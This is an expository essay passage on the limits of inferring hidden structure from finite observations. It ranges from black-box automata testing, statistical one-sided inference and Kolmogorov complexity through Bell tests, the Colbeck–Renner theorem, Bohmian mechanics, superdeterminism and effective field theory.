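Ashby also compares a heavy wheel on a spring, turning in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If the builder chooses the right values, the same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of readings on both machines' dials. With the works covered, an observer could run tests forever without learning which machine was underneath, because her record would establish only the relation between inputs and readings that the two share. A longer experiment would detect any one of Moore's rivals, but it would not distinguish these two machines.

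### Physical observation as a black box

Ashby thought that all real objects are black boxes. Even a bicycle is one, although its working parts are in plain view. The forces that hold the metal's atoms together ultimately connect the pedal to the wheel, and a cyclist cannot see these forces.

*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) develops this into a general account of observation. An observer learns about her surroundings by exchanging information with them, and each bit she records irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. An observer who ran on 100 watts for eighty years and used all of that energy to keep records would record fewer than 10³² bits. Her evidence is therefore a finite list of inputs and outputs, like the list in Moore's theorem.

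Fields then argues that nobody can draw a boundary around a black box, which he defines as a system about which we can have only a finite record and hypotheses. An engineer with a sealed device on her bench assumes that it does not respond to her heartbeat or the phases of the Moon. To certify this, she would have to show that none of the device's states depend on these things, including states it has not yet entered, and Moore's theorem rules that out. Fields concludes that if the observable world contains one black box, then all of it is a black box. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the device's independence of the Moon can still be an extremely good hypothesis. Fields accepts this and says that his argument does not change the ordinary methods of science.

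Fields gives the example of an observer whose only instrument is a Geiger counter. She cannot distinguish a weak source of gamma rays from one that is four times as strong and twice as far away. If she stays in one place, she also cannot distinguish a single source from radiation that fills all of space evenly. The difference could matter later, because someone might move the source. In *Decompositional equivalence* (2018), Fields reaches a similar view from the principle, which he finds in both classical and quantum physics, that the way people divide the world into systems does not affect the forces at work in it. He also tries to derive the main features of quantum theory from these ideas, but the limits on what an observer can certify do not depend on this far more ambitious claim.

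### A keypad with a secret code

A simple machine makes it easiest to see how much work it takes to look for hidden states. Suppose a keypad has two keys, 0 and 1, and outputs a 0 or a 1 after every press. One kind of keypad always outputs 0. Another kind is a lock, which outputs 1 whenever the last n presses match a secret n-digit code, and 0 otherwise. A tester wants to know which kind she has.

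She can save time by overlapping the codes. For example, the five presses 00110 contain all four two-digit codes. Mathematicians call this a de Bruijn sequence, and one exists for every code length. For 20-digit codes, she needs 2²⁰ + 19 presses, or 1,048,595, because each of the 2²⁰ codes must end on a different press and the first cannot end before the 20th.

If the output is 0 every time, the tester has ruled out every lock with a code of 20 digits or fewer, because each shorter code is part of some 20-digit one. But there are 2,097,152 codes of 21 digits, and only 1,048,575 of her presses complete a run of that length. So at least 1,048,577 of the 21-digit locks, slightly more than half, would have given her the same million zeros, as would more than 99.9 per cent of the 30-digit locks. These locks all fit the record perfectly, so how likely each one is depends on what she knew about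 keypads beforehand.

A 21-digit lock needs 21 states, one for each number of correct digits it may have received so far, from 0 to 20. Each further digit adds only one state but doubles the length of the test.

The tester has also assumed that she can try again after a mistake. If the lock jams permanently when the first digits she types are wrong, she could miss even a three-digit code in her million presses. To test for locks like that, she must be able to reset the keypad.

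### When someone knows the maximum number of states

Now suppose that she can reset the keypad and knows it has at most m states. She can then establish with a finite test that it always outputs 0, by typing each of the 2ᵐ possible sequences of m digits and resetting the keypad before each one.

The proof starts with the shortest sequence that produces a 1, if there is one. The keypad must be in a different state before each press in this sequence. If a state came up twice, she could leave out the presses in between and get the 1 with a shorter sequence. The keypad has only m states, so the sequence has at most m presses, and she has already tried it. With a limit of 20 states, the test takes 20,971,520 presses.

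The amount of testing needed grows exponentially with the number of states, whichever tests are chosen. For every binary code of m − 1 digits, there is a lock with m states that opens only if that code is entered immediately after a reset, and jams at the first wrong digit. There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ such locks, and each requires a separate test.

Moore knew about such machines, and his paper gives a combination lock as an example. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a general method, now called the W-method, for checking whether a black box matches a specification. The tester chooses a set A of input sequences that reach every state of the specification, and a set W of sequences that distinguish those states. For the turnstile, A can contain the empty sequence and a single coin, and W needs only a push. If the box may have up to k more states than the specification, she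 tries each sequence in A, then every possible sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, then each sequence in W, in all combinations, and resets the box before each test.

For a turnstile with no extra states, three tests are enough: push twice; insert a coin and push twice; insert two coins and push. Each extra state the tester allows for doubles the number of tests. Allowing for ten extra states requires 3,072 tests, and allowing for twenty requires more than three million.

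The method works because it reaches every state of the box. If the box passes, the sequences in A must lead to as many different states as the specification has, since the states they reach respond differently to W. At most k extra states remain. The shortest route to any of them from the states already reached passes only through other extra states, so it takes at most k inputs. The tests then add one more input to cover every move out of every state, and apply W to check where each move leads.

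Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester seldom has a sensible reason to think k is small, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a piece of software can double its number of states. They instead propose assuming that every state of the box lies within k inputs of a state that some sequence in A reaches. This assumption is enough for the W-method. For the turnstile with k equal to 10, the old assumption allows boxes with at most 12 states, while the new one allows some with as many as 3,071, and the same 3,072 tests cover them all. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the new assumption is enough for two broad families of methods, one of which includes the W-method. It is not always enough for three other well-known methods.

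This makes the tests much more useful in practice, but the tester still assumes a limit on what may be hidden. A turnstile that jams after one particular sequence of 15 coins and pushes would pass all 3,072 tests. In Genin and Kelly's terms, the tester has verified her claim relative to a set of possible worlds that she chose.

Engineers who infer a model of a program from its behaviour face the same problem. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) explains that a single failed test proves the model wrong, but passing every test is conclusive only if the program has at most some chosen number of states more than the model. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that even when this limit is correct, tests generated by the W-method can miss faults in some classes of system, such as thermostats, because the usual criterion for telling two states apart is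 too weak, and the tester needs a stricter one.

### Does physics supply the limit?

One reply to Moore's theorem is that physics provides a value for m. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, describes the reasoning behind the best-known figure. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space can hold, and on this view the limit is about 10⁶⁹ qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) per square metre of the region's surface. Physicists derived the bound by applying the second law of thermodynamics to thought experiments about black holes. If the cosmological constant, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, is in fact constant, galaxies more than about 20 billion light years away are receding faster than light. A sphere of that radius has a surface of roughly 4.5 × 10⁵³ square metres, so it can hold at most about 10¹²² qubits.

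This reply is better than it may seem, because Aaronson says the figure also covers undiscovered particles and whatever detail there may be in space-time itself. The figure does not come from counting known particles. He describes it as an upper limit that may be extremely loose but deserves some confidence.

Even so, nobody inside the universe could use it to complete a test. A system of 10¹²² qubits has 2 to the power of 10¹²² perfectly distinguishable states, and the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of states. Even a far smaller machine can be impossible to test completely. A keypad lock with a 410-digit binary code is simple to build, but it has about 2.6 × 10¹²³ possible codes. If the tester could press a key once every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the natural unit of time in quantum gravity), she would need more than 10⁷² years to try them all. To test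 the universe completely, she would also have to return it to its starting state repeatedly and keep her notes outside it.

A more basic problem is that the figure depends on current physics, so using it to show that nothing lies beneath current physics is circular. Suppose the observer in the top layer of the Game of Life discovers that no region of her world can hold more than one bit per cell. She is right about her world, but each of her cells is a metapixel made of smaller cells, and each of those can hold its own bit. A limit on how much the inhabitants of a layer can store or observe does not limit how much the layers beneath it can hold.

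### Counting the peaks in a distribution

Moore's machines are deterministic, but most scientific evidence consists of random samples. The same asymmetry between lower and upper limits appears there.

A density is the curve that shows how probability spreads over the possible values of a measurement, and a mode is a peak in that curve. Scientists often take peaks as a sign of hidden groups. For example, if the lengths of the fish in a lake have two peaks, there may be two age groups. In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988), the statistician David Donoho showed that a sample can support a statement such as "there are at least three modes" with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the true density is, but can never support "there are at most three" in the same way.

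Upper limits are hard to establish because a peak can be too small to notice. Suppose that a density f has a single peak, or mode, and that g is the same density except that one hundred-thousandth of the probability has moved to a narrow spike somewhere else. A sample of 1,000 from g misses the spike about 99 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, it is exactly like a sample from f. A procedure that correctly announces "at most one mode" for 95 per cent of samples from f will therefore make the same announcement, falsely, for at least 94 per cent of samples from g. A smaller spike would bring the two figures even closer together. So if a procedure must be wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time for every possible density, it can announce an upper limit no more than 5 per cent of the time even when the limit is correct, which is no better than ignoring the data and announcing the limit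 at random 5 per cent of the time.

For lower limits, Donoho uses the proportion of the sample that falls below each value. With 1,000 observations, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that these proportions are all within about 0.043 of the true probabilities. The observer finds the smallest number of peaks that a density within that margin can have. If no density with one or two peaks fits, she can report that there are at least three. As the sample grows, the margin shrinks and she can detect smaller peaks.

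Donoho's procedure counts peaks, and there may be more hidden groups than peaks. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped distributions of the same width, their combined distribution has only one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. This is another reason the count is only a lower limit on the number of groups.

### How far back the memory of a process goes

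A sequence of observations has Markov order k if k is the smallest number such that the last k observations predict the next one as well as the entire past does. A fair coin has order 0, and the letters in the original four-state system have order 1. An observer can collect good evidence that the order is greater than k. If the order were k or less, the observations that follow any particular run of k observations would behave like independent draws with fixed probabilities, and she can check whether they do.

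She cannot show in this way that the order is at most k. A coin might copy the result from a million tosses earlier with probability 0.9, and otherwise give the opposite result. If its first million tosses are fair and independent, any million tosses in a row will have exactly the statistics of a fair coin, so an observer who has seen only a million tosses has no evidence of this memory. After two million tosses, she would almost certainly detect it by comparing tosses a million apart.

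The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common method for choosing a model's order, scores each possible order by how well the best model of that order fits the data, minus a penalty for the number of parameters. With two possible results, a model of order 10 has 1,024 parameters. In *The Consistency of the BIC Markov Order Estimator* (2000), Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields proved that, if the true order is finite, BIC settles on it with probability one as the record grows. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not assume a known maximum order. But the observer can never know that the method has settled. Success also depends on the details of the penalty, since Csiszár and Shields found that a closely related method fails even for a fair coin.

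The process might also have no finite order. David Bailey showed in his doctoral thesis at Stanford (1976) that no test for this, even one that revises its yes-or-no answer as data arrive, will eventually settle on the right answer for every stationary ergodic process. These are roughly the processes whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any sufficiently long record. In *Order Estimation of Markov Chains* (2005), Gusztáv Morvai and Benjamin Weiss constructed an estimate that converges to the true order when that is finite and grows without limit when it is not. This is consistent with Bailey's result because, even when the order is infinite, the estimate is finite at every stage, and the observer cannot tell whether it will rise again.

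A simple mechanism can produce infinite order. The letters of the altered four-state system have infinite order because every earlier letter affects the forecast, although the effect fades quickly. A researcher could never describe the process completely by using longer and longer strings of letters, but she could if she thought of adding the numeral. Much can also be hidden when the order is low, as in the coin-like system, whose letters have order 0.

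### How likely the next observation is to be new

A sample can put a limit on how often unseen kinds of thing turn up, but not on how many there are. I. J. Good published the standard method for estimating how often they turn up in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations.

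Suppose a biologist traps 20 beetles. She finds seven of one species, five of another, three of a third, two of a fourth, and one each of three more. Three species appear only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next beetle belongs to a species she hasn't yet caught is 3/20, or 15 per cent.

If the catches are independent draws from the same population, she can use the beetles she has caught to estimate the chance that the next one is a new species. Any of the 20 was equally likely to have come last, and three of them belong to species absent from the other 19, so each of those three would have been new if caught last. On average, 3/20 is therefore the right estimate of the chance that a twentieth beetle is new after 19 catches, and slightly too high for the twenty-first. The estimate is rough with so few beetles, but David McAllester and Robert Schapire showed in 2000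 that the likely error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, however many species there are.

The 15 per cent could belong to one fairly common species that she happened to miss, or to a million very rare ones. She cannot rule out the million from her sample, for the same reason that Donoho's observer cannot rule out small peaks. The estimate also covers only differences she can see. If two species look identical to her, she will record them as one, and she cannot detect the mistake from the count of species seen once.

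The same reasoning gives a limit for the keypad. Suppose the tester resets it a million times, types 21 random digits each time, and never gets a 1. The Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, but she can also set an upper limit on the true chance. If it were more than three in a million, she would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no 1s, so she can take three in a million as the limit with 95 per cent confidence. A lock with a 21-digit code is well within this limit, since a random attempt opens it about once in two million tries. Such a lock would pass her entire test 62 per cent of the time.

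This limit may be enough for someone who will keep typing random digits. But it applies only if the next attempt comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A test at room temperature gives no such limit for a keypad in a freezer, and a person who already knows the code will get a 1 on the first try.

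## Whether apparent randomness hides a program

A coarse description usually treats the detail it leaves out as noise. For example, physicists can describe a tiny grain jostling in water by adding a random force to its equation of motion instead of tracking the molecules that hit it, and the predictions are right on average. In a classical model the molecules obey exact rules, so this noise comes from a process that the physicists have chosen to ignore. Other noise may also follow a rule, perhaps a short one that nobody has noticed. Finding that rule would provide a predictive refinement, but showing that no such rule exists is much harder.

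### The shortest program for a record

Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of a rule behind a record precise. For a string x, and a programming language that can express any computation, it is the length in bits of the shortest program for x:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }

Switching programming languages changes K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. No string of n bits has a complexity much above n, because a program can contain the string and print it. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string prints it.

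The digits of π look random but follow a rule. The first million decimal digits pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, with each digit making up about a tenth of the total and each pair about a hundredth. Storing them without a rule takes about 3.3 million bits, but a program of a few hundred characters can compute them. An observer given a stretch from the middle of the expansion, without its origin, would probably call it noise, although she could predict every later digit if she recognized it.

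The observer can search systematically for a rule by listing all programs in order of length and running them in turns. She gives the first program one step, then the first two programs two steps each, and so on, so that a program that never stops cannot hold up the others. Whenever a program outputs x, she records its length if it is the shortest so far. This length can fall only a finite number of times, and it eventually equals K(x). Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, proves a general version of this result for finite lists of inputs and outputs. But the observer cannot in general tell when she has found the shortest program, because a shorter one may still be running and may later output x.

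No method, however clever, can calculate the shortest program for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a program Q that goes through all strings until it finds one whose shortest program is longer than Q, and outputs that string. Q would then be shorter than the shortest program for its own output, which is impossible.

Schubert also considers records that never end. A single searcher may then never settle on an answer, even if a program produced the record. He imagines an ever-growing community of searchers, where each new member has to account for a longer stretch of the record than the last. All but a finite number of them eventually find a correct program, but there is no general way to tell which ones do.

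### Chaitin's theorem

The observer will almost always fail to prove by some other route that x has no short program. By Chaitin's theorem, any consistent formal system that can check computations, and whose proofs a computer can list, has a threshold c such that it never proves "K(x) is greater than c" for any string x.

To see why, let R be a program that searches the system's proofs one by one for a proof that some string has complexity greater than c, then outputs that string. R has to contain the system's rules, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number c, which takes very few. If c is 20,000, R is only slightly longer than 10,000 bits. If R found such a proof, it would output a string that the system had proved no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can produce. But R's run can be checked step by step within the system, so the system would also prove that R outputs the string, which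 is a contradiction. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof.

Almost every million-bit string has a complexity far above 20,000, but this system cannot prove that for any of them. Adding axioms can raise the constant, but a longer version of R sets a new limit.

### What counting programs shows

One reply is that an observer does not need a proof about her own record, because most strings are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20 bits.

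This is a good reason to expect no short program if the source makes all strings equally likely, as a fair coin does. But the observer is trying to find out whether the source is like a coin. A source that computes the digits of π always produces highly compressible strings, even though these are rare among all strings. The count gives the probability of a compressible record if the source is a coin, not the probability that the source is a coin. Some theories of inference assign shorter programs a higher probability from the start, but that is also an assumption about the source.

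Counting is more useful for showing that a record is not noise. If the observer finds a program more than 100 bits shorter than her record, she can safely reject a fair coin as the source, because a coin would produce such a compressible record less than once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. As with Moore's theorem on hidden states, finite evidence can reveal hidden structure but cannot rule it out in the same way.

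### Programs that pass for noise

Some programs may be undetectable in practice even though a search would eventually find them. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a much longer string. It is secure if its output and a series of coin tosses have almost the same chance of passing any efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length, and the chances are almost the same if their difference shrinks faster than one over any power of that length.

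A small program with a 256-bit seed can generate a terabyte of output. The output has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program and the seed are enough to reproduce it. An observer who knew the program could look for the seed by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, but at a billion billion seeds per second this would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years.

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do not exist, every efficient generator fails some efficient test, and an observer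 with limited computing power can detect more generated output than she now seems able to.

If secure pseudorandom generators exist, the hidden program is a refinement that fixes every bit of the record but gives an observer with limited computing power no practical advantage until she learns the seed.

### Bell's theorem and the CHSH inequality

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a much more powerful way to test for hidden rules. It uses two records instead of one and depends on experimenters choosing what to measure.

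A source sends out pairs of photons, one to an experimenter called Alice and the other to Bob, who is far away. For each photon, Alice chooses one of two settings of her measuring device, 0 or 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. Bob does the same. Suppose the photons carry hidden information λ from the source, which can include a program of any length, its seed and a table of answers. Suppose also that each result depends only on λ and on the setting at that end. For a given λ, let A₀ and A₁ be the results Alice would get at her two settings, and B₀ and B₁ the results Bob would get at his. Then consider the quantity

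A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

Bob's two values are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs, S, lies between −2 and 2. This is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. The limit still holds if λ fixes only the probabilities of the results, because such a theory is equivalent to one with extra random numbers in λ.

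Alice and Bob can each use only one setting per pair, so they must estimate the four averages from different pairs. The inequality therefore needs a further premise, that their choices are independent of λ. Otherwise the pairs they measure at one combination of settings might differ systematically from the rest.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value of S. For a suitable entangled pair, two polarizers at an angle θ to each other give the same result with probability cos²θ, so the average product of the results is cos 2θ. Let Alice's settings be 0° and 45°, and Bob's 22.5° and −22.5°. In three of the four combinations, the settings differ by 22.5°, which gives an average product of about 0.707. In the last, they differ by 67.5°, which gives about −0.707. The last term in S has a minus sign, so all four contributions are positive and S is 2√2, or about 2.83.

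Experiments agree with quantum theory. Poh (2015), in *Approaching Tsirelson's bound in a photon pair experiment*, reports a value of 2.82759 ± 0.00051. Early experiments left loopholes because a signal could have passed between the stations in time to affect the results, or the detectors missed too many particles. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, point out that later experiments closed all the major loopholes, and conclude that no local hidden-variable theory can describe nature.

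This result does not depend on anyone failing to find a pattern. A secure pseudorandom generator can make Alice's and Bob's records each look like coin tosses. But no pair of programs, however much computing power they have, can raise S above 2 if they share only what they had at the source and cannot predict the settings.

### Could a better theory predict a little more?

Bell's theorem excludes hidden information that explains the results locally. It leaves open whether some other theory could predict results better than quantum theory without determining them. Anthony Leggett proposed a model in which each particle carries a hidden direction, alongside some non-local variables. Someone who knew the direction could predict a result correctly 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent using quantum theory.

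Colbeck and Renner (2010; final version 2011) prove in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* that, under certain assumptions, no extra information can improve quantum theory's predictions. They assume that quantum theory predicts the statistics correctly and that experimenters can choose measurement settings freely. Free choice here means that a setting can be independent of everything outside its future light cone, the region that a signal from the choice could reach without exceeding the speed of light. They also assume that quantum theory can describe a measurement as a reversible process if the description includes the apparatus and enough of its surroundings. Finally, the extra information must be available at any time, and its behaviour must not depend on when or where someone looks at it.

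The main part of the proof uses a longer version of the CHSH test. Alice and Bob now have N settings each. They arrange these in a chain that alternates between her polarizer angles and his, with neighbours differing by 45°/N. Quantum theory predicts that results at neighbouring settings almost always agree. The two ends of the chain are nearly at right angles, so results there almost always disagree. Let I be the sum of the probabilities of all the exceptions, which are a disagreement between neighbours or an agreement between the ends. Quantum theory gives

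I = 2N sin²(45°/N),

which approaches zero as N grows.

Suppose that, given the extra information c, Alice's first result is +1 with probability ½ + β. Because the settings are chosen freely, neither person's odds given c depend on the other's setting. Bob's result at the neighbouring setting must therefore have nearly the same bias towards +1, since the two results rarely disagree. The same reasoning carries the bias along the whole chain to Bob's last setting. But results at the two ends almost always disagree, so Bob's last result must be biased towards −1 by about the same amount. The probability of +1 has to fall by 2β along the way, and each link can change it by no more than the probability of an exception there. So 2β cannot be larger than I for that value of c, and averaging over c, the extra information improves predictions by at most I/2. This bound is about 0.29 with two settings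 each and about 0.006 with a hundred, and it approaches zero as N grows.

The first argument covers maximally entangled particles. To extend the result to other measurements, Colbeck and Renner add a second measurement that splits the more likely outcomes into finer ones until all are about equally probable. By their third premise, the apparatus is then almost maximally entangled with the system and its surroundings, so the first argument applies.

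### Objections to Colbeck and Renner's theorem

Most critics focus on the freedom premise. Del Santo and Gisin explain that it is stronger than the freedom premise in Bell's theorem and a ban on faster-than-light messages put together. Some hidden-variable theories satisfy both of those conditions but violate the stronger premise. Defenders reply that a free choice should be correlated only with things it could have caused, and that Bell himself described free variables this way. Critics have also questioned the extension to other measurements, because it requires another assumption about how a richer theory would represent reversible quantum processes.

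A different objection is that the theorem does not make clear what would count as an extension. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) distinguishes extensions that anyone could test from those that only add unobservable structure, and argues that a testable extension would have to violate the standard quantum predictions in some circumstances. If so, Colbeck and Renner's first premise already excludes testable extensions. Their theorem is still informative about a world in which quantum statistics hold everywhere, but it cannot exclude an out-of-range refinement that changes those statistics under conditions nobody has tried.

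### How much room experiments leave

Real equipment never brings I down to zero. In *An experimental test of all theories with predictive power beyond quantum theory*, Stuart, Slater and colleagues (2011) measured I with entangled photons, using between two and seven settings on each side. They added a small allowance for any bias in the individual results. Their best limit, from six settings, was that no theory could improve the chance of a correct prediction by more than 0.194 ± 0.003. Perfect equipment would have given a limit of 0.102. These figures are from the preprint of the paper, which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2012.

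The limit excludes Leggett's model, which requires an improvement of 0.25, and any local theory that fixes every result, which requires 0.5. The limit holds only if the settings are chosen freely. The experiment left open loopholes involving signals between the stations and missed photons, so Stuart and colleagues had to assume that closing them would not change the results.

More settings should give a tighter limit, but each one adds errors. Christensen, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring the limits of quantum nonlocality with entangled photons*, used a cleaner source and got their best result, I = 0.126 ± 0.001, with 18 settings. Leaving aside any bias in the individual results, this allows an improvement of at most about 0.063.

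Sheng, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Orbital Angular Momentum Experimental Bound on the Maximum Predictive Power*, extended the method to measurements with up to six possible results, using the twist of a light wave instead of its polarization. With two results, they found I to be 0.245 ± 0.007, a weaker limit than the one from 2015. With three, they found 0.524, below the 0.593 or so that their inequality requires of a local theory that fixes every result. With four, the threshold works out to 0.375 and they measured 0.835, so their inequality does not limit predictive power. They acknowledge that the inequality becomes looser with more than two results.

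A theory that raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 would be compatible with all of these measurements. Better experiments can shrink the largest possible improvement, but it reaches zero only if the quantum predictions hold exactly for unlimited N.

### Certified random numbers

Engineers can use the same reasoning to produce random numbers without trusting the device that makes them. If S is well above 2 and the test's premises hold, nobody can have known all the results in advance. A further calculation then turns these partly unpredictable results into a shorter, almost perfectly random string.

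Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder reported a public service of this kind in *Nature* in June 2025. In its first 40 days it completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, each success producing 512 random bits. The guarantee assumes that no signal can pass between the two stations during a measurement. It also assumes that the settings are unpredictable at the source and that the final calculation has an independent random seed, so the service needs some randomness to begin with.

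A team from JPMorganChase, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and several other institutions reported a different method in *Nature* in March 2025. They sent unpredictable calculations over the internet to a 56-qubit quantum computer and required quick answers. Supercomputers then checked whether a sample of the answers had the pattern that quantum theory predicts. The team certified 71,313 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability. This figure assumes that an adversary with realistic resources could not have imitated the quantum computer quickly enough with ordinary computers, and the team analysed only a restricted class of adversaries. The method cannot rely on separation between two stations, so a faster way to simulate the calculations would undermine the guarantee.

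### Bohmian mechanics

Bohmian mechanics puts an exact rule behind quantum randomness. In this theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm developed in 1952, every particle always has a definite position, and the quantum wave function determines how it moves. Results look random because nobody knows the exact starting positions. If those positions follow the distribution that quantum theory prescribes, Bohmian mechanics reproduces the quantum predictions.

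Bohmian mechanics can exceed the CHSH limit because it is not local, meaning that what Alice does to her photon can immediately affect Bob's at any distance. Colbeck and Renner say that this violates their freedom premise, since someone who knew the hidden positions would find that Bob's odds depended on Alice's setting. In some frames of reference, her choice would then be correlated with something that had already happened. Supporters of Bohmian mechanics can reply that events have one true order, even if no experiment reveals it, and that the choices are free with respect to that order. Colbeck and Renner accept that a weaker premise might replace theirs in a world with a universal time, but they see no sign of such a time in experiments.

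A simple non-local program can reproduce some quantum correlations. Ben Toner and Dave Bacon found that, for the most strongly entangled pair of two-state particles, shared random numbers and a single bit sent from one station to the other can reproduce all the quantum correlations for standard measurements. If the measurements are far apart and almost simultaneous, the bit has to travel faster than light.

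A hidden influence might travel faster than light but still at a finite speed. Del Santo and Gisin describe an experiment with photons sent over 18 kilometres that showed such an influence would have to be at least about 10,000 times as fast as light. They also explain a theorem that excludes every finite speed if messages cannot travel faster than light. With three or four experimenters, any finite-speed influence that reproduced all the quantum correlations would let them send messages faster than light. Nobody has carried out the corresponding experiment. The theorem does not apply to Bohmian mechanics, because its influences are instantaneous.

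If the particles' positions follow the quantum distribution everywhere, Bohmian mechanics is an idle refinement of quantum theory. It would be an out-of-range refinement if the positions followed a different one under conditions nobody has examined, such as those in the very early universe. Experiments that agree with quantum theory cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Superdeterminism

In a superdeterministic theory, influences are local, but the settings are not independent of the hidden information. If one program determines both the hidden information the photons carry and the settings Alice and Bob choose, the derivation of the CHSH inequality fails. The program could then produce any value of S up to 4, so the theory also has to explain why experiments give about 2.83.

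Critics often call this a conspiracy, because the source would have to be coordinated with whatever the experimenters use to pick their settings. Hossenfelder (2011), in *Testing super-deterministic hidden variables theories*, argues that the dependence could have a less contrived origin. For example, the wave function might be so smooth that its values in one region fix its values everywhere. Changing a detector would then also change the state of the particle travelling toward it.

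Hossenfelder proposes testing some theories of this kind by measuring the same particle repeatedly in a very small apparatus. In ordinary quantum theory, measuring one property can erase the result of an earlier measurement of another, so the results vary from one round to the next. If hidden variables in the apparatus determine the results, the same results should recur until those variables change. Hossenfelder estimates that the variables would change in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds with an ordinary detector, far too quickly for anyone to notice the repetition, but in about a microsecond with a microscopic one, which is long enough for a photon to cross a millimetre-sized apparatus many times. A negative result would count against theories in which the hidden variables come from the apparatus, but not against superdeterminism in general.

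Physicists have also tried to make the dependence less plausible. In 2018 a team used light from distant quasars to choose the settings, so any coordination would have had to begin at least 7.8 billion years ago. The experiment does not exclude a common cause that early. Del Santo and Gisin report that suitable Bell tests still work if the settings are only slightly independent of the hidden information, but that no test works without some independence.

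Tests without a choice of settings do not solve the problem. In one design, three sources send particles to three experimenters, each of whom repeats one fixed measurement. This test assumes that the sources are independent instead of assuming free choice. Del Santo and Gisin note that devices with a memory of earlier rounds and a little prior coordination can imitate the quantum results, and they say this loophole cannot be closed.

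Colbeck and Renner accept that nobody can ever rule out a deterministic universe, although a machine that reliably predicted experimenters' choices would refute their premise that those choices are free. That premise limits what may be hidden, because it excludes any hidden variable that links the source to the settings. Experiments therefore rule out local programs behind quantum results only if the premise holds, much as a test of a keypad is complete only if the keypad has no more than an assumed number of states. But free choice is far harder to give up than a guess about a keypad. Medical researchers rely on a similar premise when they toss a coin to decide which patients receive a drug. If the coin could be secretly coordinated with the patients' health, a successful trial would be no evidence that the drug works.

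## How physics hides finer levels and limits their effects

Isaac Newton calculated the orbits of the planets without knowing what planets are made of. He needed their masses, which already reflect nearly everything about their composition that affects an orbit. Similarly, chemists need to know the mass and electric charge of a nucleus but almost nothing about its structure. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) uses examples like these to explain how a theory can be accurate while leaving out most of the detail. A few measured constants account for the main effects of the detail, and the remaining effects are usually too small to notice. Finer levels are therefore easy to miss, but for the same reason an undiscovered one may make very little difference.

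### Effective field theory and decoupling

An effective field theory is a quantum field theory that includes only the particles light enough to matter at the energies of interest, and physicists trust it only up to some maximum energy. Higher energies correspond to shorter distances, so physicists usually look for finer levels by colliding particles with more energy.

They can allow for heavier particles without knowing what those particles are. They write down the known interactions and then add every other interaction among the light particles that the theory's symmetries permit:

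known interactions + (c₁/M) O₁ + (c₂/M²) O₂ + …

Here M is the mass of the heavy particles, each O is an added interaction, and each c is a number that depends on the hidden physics. At energy E, a term divided by Mⁿ has an effect of roughly (E/M)ⁿ. In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, the physicist Steven Weinberg stresses that physicists may not omit terms for simplicity, because only a fundamental theory could justify that. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) describes how physicists search for such terms before they have a machine powerful enough to make the heavy particles.

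Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved the main result about heavy particles, the decoupling theorem, in 1975. Bonanno, Polonyi and Zappalà explain in *Renormalization Group Analysis of the Heavy Field Decoupling in a Scalar Theory* that a heavy particle can change light particles' masses and the strengths of their interactions, or have effects that shrink as a power of the energy divided by the heavy particle's mass. Physicists find the light particles' masses and interaction strengths by measuring them, and never see what the values would be without the heavy particle, so only the shrinking effects could reveal it. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* notes that decoupling allowed physicists to discover quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, without knowing about the larger theory that contains it.

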